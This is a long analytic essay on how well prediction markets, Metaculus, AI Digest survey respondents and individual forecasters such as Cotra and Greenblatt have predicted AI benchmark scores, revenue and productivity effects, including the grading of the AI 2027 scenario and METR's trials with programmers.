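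A market can be accurate without a large crowd. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports on a study of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades brought most of the new information into prices. An AI contract may need only a few well-informed traders, but it has to be worth their time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that sport accounts for 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, so a skilled trader can often earn more elsewhere.

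### Why long-dated prices can stay wrong

A contract that runs for years ties up the traders' money until it resolves. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI milestone has a 2% chance of happening within three years, but "yes" costs 5 cents. A trader can bet against it by buying "no" at 95 cents. On average she'll get back 98 cents, a gain of about 3% over three years, or 1% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, she has no reason to correct the price.

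In general, let p be the true chance, r the yearly return available elsewhere and T the number of years. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only if it costs less than

p / (1 + r)ᵀ,

and buying "no" only if it costs less than

(1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

With p = 2%, r = 4% and T = 3, these limits are 1.8 cents and 87.1 cents. A "no" price of 87.1 cents corresponds to a "yes" price of 12.9 cents. So someone who knows the true chance has no reason to trade while the price of "yes" is between about 2 and 13 cents. Interest on the traders' stakes would narrow this range, and fees would widen it.

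Most of the range lies above 2%, so long-dated contracts on unlikely events will tend to be too expensive. If such an event happens, a price of 10% may look like foresight when it was partly due to the cost of waiting.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reports that long after news organisations had called the 2020 US election for Biden, a Trump landslide still traded at about 9% on PredictIt, although it had become impossible. High transaction costs, long waits and legal limits on stakes left professional traders little to gain by betting against it. Trading has grown enormously since then, but most AI milestones are further away than the end of a vote count, so long waits may still deter traders from correcting prices.

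Manifold uses play money, so its traders don't give up any interest on their savings. They can still run out of play money to bet on other questions, which makes distant contracts less attractive there too. Real money doesn't guarantee better forecasts, either. In a comparison of election forecasts that Astral Codex Ten discusses, Metaculus beat the well-known statistical forecaster FiveThirtyEight. Manifold came close to it and beat every real-money market. (A later note in the same post adds that this may have been peculiar to the 2022 elections, and that markets had tied with FiveThirtyEight overall.)

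### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus's main aggregate is the Community Prediction, which Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes as a time-weighted combination of all the individual forecasts.

In 2023 the aggregate was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight, to keep forecasts that people had forgotten to update from dominating. Suppose three people forecast 10%, 12% and 15% last year, and two people forecast 40% and 50% this week. The ordinary median is 15%. If each recent forecast counts three times as much as an old one (an invented weight), the total weight is 9. The cumulative weight, counted from the lowest forecast, passes 4.5 at the 40% forecast, so the weighted median is 40%.

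Metaculus also calculated a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the result, which means moving it further from 50%. One common method is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The justification is that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, so if many forecasters with different evidence lean the same way, their combined evidence supports a stronger conclusion. But if they all relied on the same news story, extremising makes the aggregate overconfident.

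The two systems also reward different things. A trader profits only when she disagrees with the price and is right, while a Metaculus forecaster gets credit for accuracy and competes for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the people who did well in a recent Metaculus Cup shared $5,000, while one unusually successful trader turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Someone with valuable information about AI therefore has much more reason to trade on it than to submit a forecast to Metaculus, provided enough people are willing to bet against her.

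### Disputed rules and inside knowledge

Prediction-market contracts on AI progress are hard to write. Polymarket settles its regular contract on which company has the best AI model by using a public leaderboard, where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. This avoids arguments about what "best" means and makes the contract easy to settle, but it also means that traders are forecasting votes, release dates and the leaderboard's settings. The contract is also of little use for judging whether forecasters expect too much or too little progress, because one company will be in first place whether the models improve quickly or slowly.

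Relying on a single source to settle a market creates a further risk. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes a Polymarket bet on the war in Ukraine that settled according to an online map. An unauthorized edit to the map showed a rapid Russian advance, and a few traders made a return of 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents per contract.

Metaculus questions can also be ambiguous. In August 2023 a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, well above the 69.6% that had counted as the record at the end of June. One reader saw nothing in the text of Metaculus's question that excluded this result. Another pointed to a comment from early 2022 that ruled out calculators because a program could find many of the answers by trying every possibility. A forecaster who had read the question but not the comments could have predicted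 AI progress correctly and still scored badly.

The people who know most about unreleased models are often forbidden to share what they know. The participant in Hypermind and the XPT who knew GPT-4's MMLU score early skipped the MMLU question in both contests, but not everyone with inside information abstains. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize.

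Insider trading is arguably useful because it makes the price more accurate. The main objection is that an employee who trades on confidential results is breaking a promise to her employer. Her trades may also drive away outsiders who don't want to bet against someone who already knows the answer, which leaves less money in the market. Insider trading also makes it harder to judge forecasting skill from a market's record, because an insider may know what her company will release next month but has much less of an advantage over a three-year period. A market that owes its accuracy to insiders could have an excellent record on monthly contracts and no special skill on longer ones.

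### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with cash prizes and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto's analysis, also published by Open Philanthropy, covers the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and found the percentile at which the true value fell.

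Across all 69 questions the percentiles were spread evenly, as one would expect from an unbiased forecaster. The picture changed when Prieto separated the questions by subject:

| Subject | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|
| Scores on ML benchmarks | too little progress |
| Computing power, such as the total in the world's top 500 supercomputers | too much |
| Number of new papers in parts of ML | too much |
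| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

The forecasts therefore showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. If the tournament had asked only about benchmarks, as the Hypermind contest did, its results would have been further evidence that forecasters expect too little progress.

One interpretation is that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lagged behind. Prieto had doubts about this. The supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So the benchmark result is more relevant to AI capabilities than the results on computing power and papers, and the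 pooled result is the least useful.

The forecasts about AI were only modestly informative. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a number or date. These scores compare a forecast with a flat distribution, which treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. If the site used natural logarithms, a score of 0.701 means that the forecast gave the true value about twice the probability density that the flat distribution did, and a score of 2.17 means nearly nine times as much. About 30% of the forecasts about AI did worse than the flat distribution.

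This gap doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse at forecasting AI. Prieto suggested that the questions might have been harder or that people put less effort into them. The scoring method could also contribute, because a wider permitted range makes the flat distribution easier to beat. Making the range ten times wider while keeping the forecast the same raises the score by ln(10), or 2.3 points. A range about four times wider could therefore produce the whole difference between 0.701 and 2.17.

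Prieto compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years and found no sign that accuracy was worse when questions took longer to resolve after closing. But his 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. If the unit was a day, which seems likely from the size of the numbers, a year's delay could have changed the score by up to 0.73 points in either direction. That is more than the average score, so the data were too noisy to rule out a large decline in accuracy.

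The number of forecasters made no detectable difference either, perhaps because every question had at least 25. The misses were sometimes large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, values between the 10th and the 50th should be four times as common as values below the 10th.

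An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew on top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto reports that 34 of those questions had resolved. On the 11 that asked for a quantity, he found an average log score of 1.766 and no sign of bias. On the 23 yes/no questions, he found very weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. Taken literally, his estimate implies that events they called 70% likely happened about 85% of the time, but his uncertainty interval just includes perfect calibration.

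Some of the early AI questions had very few participants. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) found that a quarter of the way through a question's life, the typical question in the separate AI section had 12 predictions, compared with 39 elsewhere. According to Prieto, a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, whereas he found that they expected too little on benchmarks.

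### Whether Metaculus did better than chance

In March 2023 another analysis claimed that Metaculus's forecasts on yes/no questions about AI were close to chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237 from a sample of questions. Metaculus replied with a study of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 asking for a quantity. On the full set, the Community Prediction scored 0.207.

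For quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To calculate it, one takes every threshold x in the permitted range and treats "will the answer be at or below x?" as a separate yes/no question. The CRPS is the average Brier score across all of these questions. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, y is the true answer and the range has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

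CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the term in square brackets is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

| | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction was 17% better than the baseline on yes/no questions and 44% better on questions about quantities. Each score is an average over the whole time the question was open, so forecasters had to be accurate early to do well. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and it still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

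The result on quantities is good evidence that the forecasts contained information. The yes/no result is weaker evidence, because always answering 50% is a low standard. If 30% of a set of questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Showing skill beyond that would require comparing the forecasts with the base rate, or with simple rules like those that did well in the XPT. Metaculus also has a stake in the result, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data and code.

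The table also suggests that extremising, combined with giving more weight to good forecasters, helped on yes/no questions and slightly hurt on quantities. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the study's authors, explained that the community was already overconfident on the quantities with the worst scores, and extremising made this worse. The forecasters probably shared much the same evidence and assumptions on those questions, and extremising isn't justified when they do.

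Both 2023 analyses end within months of GPT-4's release. Metaculus forecast MATH and MMLU scores well that summer, but these are only two closely related results. The study of a million forecasts discussed below includes newer Metaculus questions but pools them with prediction-market contracts.

### A million forecasts, few of them about AI

In October 2026, PNAS published the largest test of these forecasts so far. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, made over ten years in 12 subject areas. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding that events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time.

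NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, says forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's term. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The forecasts became sharper. Suppose that 50 of 100 events will happen and every early forecast is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Later, half of the forecasts are 90% and half are 10%, and the events happen at those rates. Calibration is perfect both times, but the Brier score improves to 0.09. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can therefore still be improved, contrary to Tabarrok's comment that one "can't beat" events happening as often as predicted.

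The study found that forecasters' probabilities were too high for technological events, wars and international relations, and too low for elections. This need not conflict with the evidence that people underestimate AI progress, since "technology" is much broader than AI and yes/no contracts often depend on whether something happens by a deadline. Products are often late, and the cost of tying up money can keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Forecasters might expect too many launches and still underestimate how well the launched models will do on tests. In Prieto's results, forecasts were similarly too low for benchmarks and too high for most other measures.

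AI questions can also account for only a small part of the overall result. In a Globes interview, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead says that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. That leaves roughly 200,000 on all other topics, and many of those aren't independent. For example, if ten companies compete to have the best model in a given month, a market may offer ten contracts, nine of which must resolve "no". Gilead also says that accuracy falls as events get further away, which suggests that Prieto found no change in accuracy at longer horizons because his sample was small.

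A well-calibrated market can still be less accurate than other forecasters. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's superforecasters on 25 recent central-bank decisions and found that the results did not support Polymarket's claim to be the most accurate. Good Judgment is a competitor, and central banks are much more predictable than AI labs, so this is only modest evidence about how the two would compare on AI.

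### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

Several groups forecast whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July of that year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

In July 2024 DeepMind announced a silver-level score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. Forecasting the 2025 result was much easier after that than it had been in 2022. A market price of 50% in August 2024 would get a better log score than a 16% forecast from early 2022, but it would be weaker evidence of foresight.

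Two of the best-known early forecasts of whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. By February 2022, Christiano had put the chance of gold by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. If their forecasts are treated as exactly 8% and 16%, AI's gold-level result in 2025 favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, which is weak evidence.

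In the XPT later that year, domain experts gave the outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts were close to Christiano, while the superforecasters' probability was about a seventh of Yudkowsky's, although they had several more months to see progress such as Minerva's jump on MATH. This is the most informative difference among the four, but it concerns a single event.

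Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests. In 2025 neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rules. He was too pessimistic about gold but right to expect that the hardest problem would take longer. A contract on gold alone would not have tested the second forecast.

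## Forecasters who follow AI closely

Christiano and Yudkowsky are among the people who follow AI closely, many of whom work on AI safety. The best record of this group's forecasts is a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI. AI Digest collected several hundred people's forecasts for the end of 2025 and compared them with the outcomes.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

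The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. After filtering, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

AI Digest's respondents selected themselves, and most were early in their careers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The ML researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance by 2042, but AI Impacts asked about physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, while AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance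 that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, so two benchmarks have a second starting value. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Interval coverage |
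|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (ML engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
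| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. Some of the outcomes are uncertain, however. The RE-Bench score is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores are not strictly comparable.

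On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that labs would work hard on such a prominent test and that scores rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score fell short of the forecasts. But the models Epoch had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% could be right only if one model solved more problems than all of those models combined.

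Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench of all the benchmarks. Some respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. The organisers also gave respondents a starting value of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the starting value. If respondents had added 27 points to 45% instead, their median would have been 72%, halving the error.

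Four yes/no questions were about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, which then ran from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would. Both ratings rose within months. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. They gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise to high, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question can't be resolved.

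The third "yes" is open to dispute. OpenAI also changed how it rated chemical and biological risks in April, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to resolve as ambiguous. If the question counts as a "yes", the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Without it, the other two average 0.141.

### o3 and the outdated revenue figure

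The median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was close to the actual result, but it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. These must be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier median. The typical forecast was therefore roughly 10% before the announcement and roughly 50% after it.

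About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement. If the survey had closed a month earlier or opened a month later, its FrontierMath forecast would have looked mediocre. Those who answered afterward also reacted to a number that was probably too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's evaluations, where o3's best score was 18.7%.

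LEAP's panellists forecast the same quantity at least five months later, and most of them gave less than 32%. They missed by about as much as the respondents who had just seen o3, but in the opposite direction.

Revenue was the largest miss. The question asked for annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue times 12. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure, and

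3.4 × $6.4 billion = $21.8 billion.

The outdated baseline therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest arose because respondents didn't expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

### Why good coverage on seven questions says little about calibration

Fewer than two in five of the people who answered a question also gave an 80% interval for it. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these intervals contained the outcome, which looks like excellent calibration.

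But all 146 intervals on SWE-bench Verified were scored against a single outcome, so they aren't 146 separate tests. If everyone had given the same interval, coverage would have been 0% or 100%, no matter how well calibrated they were. The 87.0% coverage on SWE-bench Verified therefore isn't evidence that people were underconfident about coding, and the 57.7% coverage on revenue doesn't by itself prove that they were overconfident about revenue.

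Each person also gave at most seven intervals. Even if the questions were independent, someone whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time would get five or more of seven right 42% of the time. The questions probably were not independent, since five were benchmarks on which much the same models set the records. The results are compatible with both good calibration and considerable overconfidence.

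Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning and security researcher, found a way to test for overconfidence before any outcomes are known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers to make 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no answer from 0% to 100% fell inside more than half of the readers' 90% confidence intervals. At least half of the readers must therefore be wrong, when only a tenth should be. Intervals of 20–40% and 60–80%, for example, can't both be right, and too many readers gave narrow intervals in different places.

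Bad luck with the outcome can't explain this, because no outcome would have fallen within enough of the intervals. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, whereas calibrated forecasters who did this badly on one question would make up for it on others. His readers were forecasting two to five years ahead, which may be why they did worse than AI Digest's respondents. The people who volunteered an interval to AI Digest may also have been more careful than average.

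### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey despite some bias in her forecasts. When she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced. She had also predicted revenue of only $17 billion.

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts for the end of the year. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then, at a 50% success rate, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. That median implies a doubling every five months. She was already more bullish than the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April, who expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to double about every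 seven months.

By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In February, METR had already estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, two and a half times her 80th percentile from seven weeks before. METR may never be able to check this, because models have solved nearly all of its tasks.

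Her revenue forecast may also be too low. She predicted $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together in December, and the first two had reached $100 billion by July. But her 80th percentile was $300 billion, so the outcome will probably be within her range.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten concrete tasks by the end of 2026, giving about an 80% chance to each of five easier tasks and about a 20% chance to each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel (a game told mainly through text and pictures). It was nowhere near organising a wedding, one of the harder tasks. Another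 harder task was writing a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but people disagreed about whether they could write up the results themselves.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The counts don't show this very clearly. About 60% of the forecast period had passed. If each task's chances were spread evenly over the year, one would expect

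0.6 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 3

of the ten by mid-August. She had two clear cases, one probable and one disputed. If AI systems are more likely to reach such milestones late in the year, she should have expected fewer than three, so she may well have been somewhat too cautious. Her evidence for this is better in mathematics than in games, video or logistics.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has changed his forecasts in both directions. At the start of 2025 he thought it plausible that a time horizon of eight hours was months away. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, models were still well short of that length. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected METR's horizon to double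 about every 170 days over the next two years.

He reversed this within about seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his new probability for the same date as just under 30%. Part of the increase comes from a slightly weaker definition, and he put the chance of full automation at perhaps 26%. He now thought METR's horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and several new models had exceeded his expectations.

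Greenblatt also said he had underestimated the time horizon on software tasks that need no new ideas and have results that are easy to check. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now put it at around 20 times as long and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. On such tasks a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its errors, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project.

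A reader of the 2025 post asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single model, and in hindsight he probably was. But revising a forecast in one direction and then the other is not in itself a sign of poor forecasting, since a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was similar to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AI that could replace human programmers was 2030. The scenario describes one possible future, so checking it against events doesn't quite test what each writer believed.

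According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as increasingly autonomous coding agents, were on schedule. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85% and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

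The 65% depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The project averaged by category instead, which can hide errors in opposite directions. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 80% grade for money averages revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which were behind. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve one uses. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the forecasting model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

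By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. The project had removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that reality was catching up. The scenario's worst remaining error was its prediction of how much the public would worry about AI. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this.

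Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast of the next five years of AI in a 2021 post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post highly but notes some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The reviewer also worked on AI 2027, so he is not neutral.

### Whether the group is just bullish

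People who always expect fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast, as the XPT's AI experts may have done. This doesn't fully explain the 2025 results, because the most bullish forecasters did not do best that year. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several failed predictions. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of the year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own system would reach AGI, which he defined as proving theorems as well as he could. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while the AI Digest survey's median forecast was about right on benchmarks. Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

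Some of the bullish forecasters also knew when to predict less than others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three staff members in the 2025 survey: 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where the crowd was too low, and on public concern about AI, where the crowd was too high. General enthusiasm about AI can't easily explain both. However, the list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and the project helped to run the survey. (Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.)

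Not everyone in the group has always been bullish. In 2021, Lifland expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did. He says in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that the MATH results were one reason he moved a longer-range median earlier, to 2050.

The objection is still partly right. People who signed up for an AI forecasting survey in late 2024 had often become interested because AI was improving quickly, and there has not yet been a slow year to show whether they would notice a slowdown. They also read the same results and each other's posts. Greenblatt and the AI 2027 writers both moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026, partly because of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the 2026 change for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore much weaker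 evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently.

AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, will provide another year of forecasts to check. Its questions run to the end of December, and its organisers do not seem to have published results as of October. One question is how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. A Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies this question, and its traders at one point gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months.

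## Forecasts of what AI does outside benchmarks

In two randomized trials, forecasters predicted that AI would help people much more than it did. Their forecasts of benchmark scores, by contrast, have more often been too low than too high.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

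METR measured the percentage change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. Outside experts received a detailed description of the trial and predicted the result. The ML experts included staff of leading AI labs.

| | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 ML experts | −38% |
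| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%, so all of these estimates were far outside it. The ML experts expected tasks to take 0.62 times as long with AI, and they took 1.19 times as long, a miss by a factor of 1.9. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.)

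METR paid the experts for accuracy, which gave them some reason to think carefully. Most could earn up to $50, depending on the squared error in their predicted ratio of time without AI to time with it. Someone who expected AI to save 38% of the time predicted a ratio of 1.61. The actual ratio was 0.84, so that person earned about $20.

The experts also had some reason for optimism, since earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% in one and 56% in another. Those tasks were artificial and mostly self-contained. METR's programmers worked on projects they already knew very well, which averaged over a million lines of code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But the experts knew which projects were in the trial, so they could have allowed for the differences between those projects and the earlier tasks.

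The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about how AI would affect the time their work took, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

All 88 experts forecast the same quantity, so their shared error is only one observation about forecasters. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their result, because AI may well speed up people who work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

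### Whether newer tools make the forecasts look better

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

The true savings are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up has grown. The interval for the returning programmers includes the 24% saving that the original group had predicted and just reaches the ML experts' forecast of 38%.

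METR's other measurements suggest larger gains but are less rigorous. In one, METR (2026) examined records of 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff ran with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which implied time savings by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis considers these numbers a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

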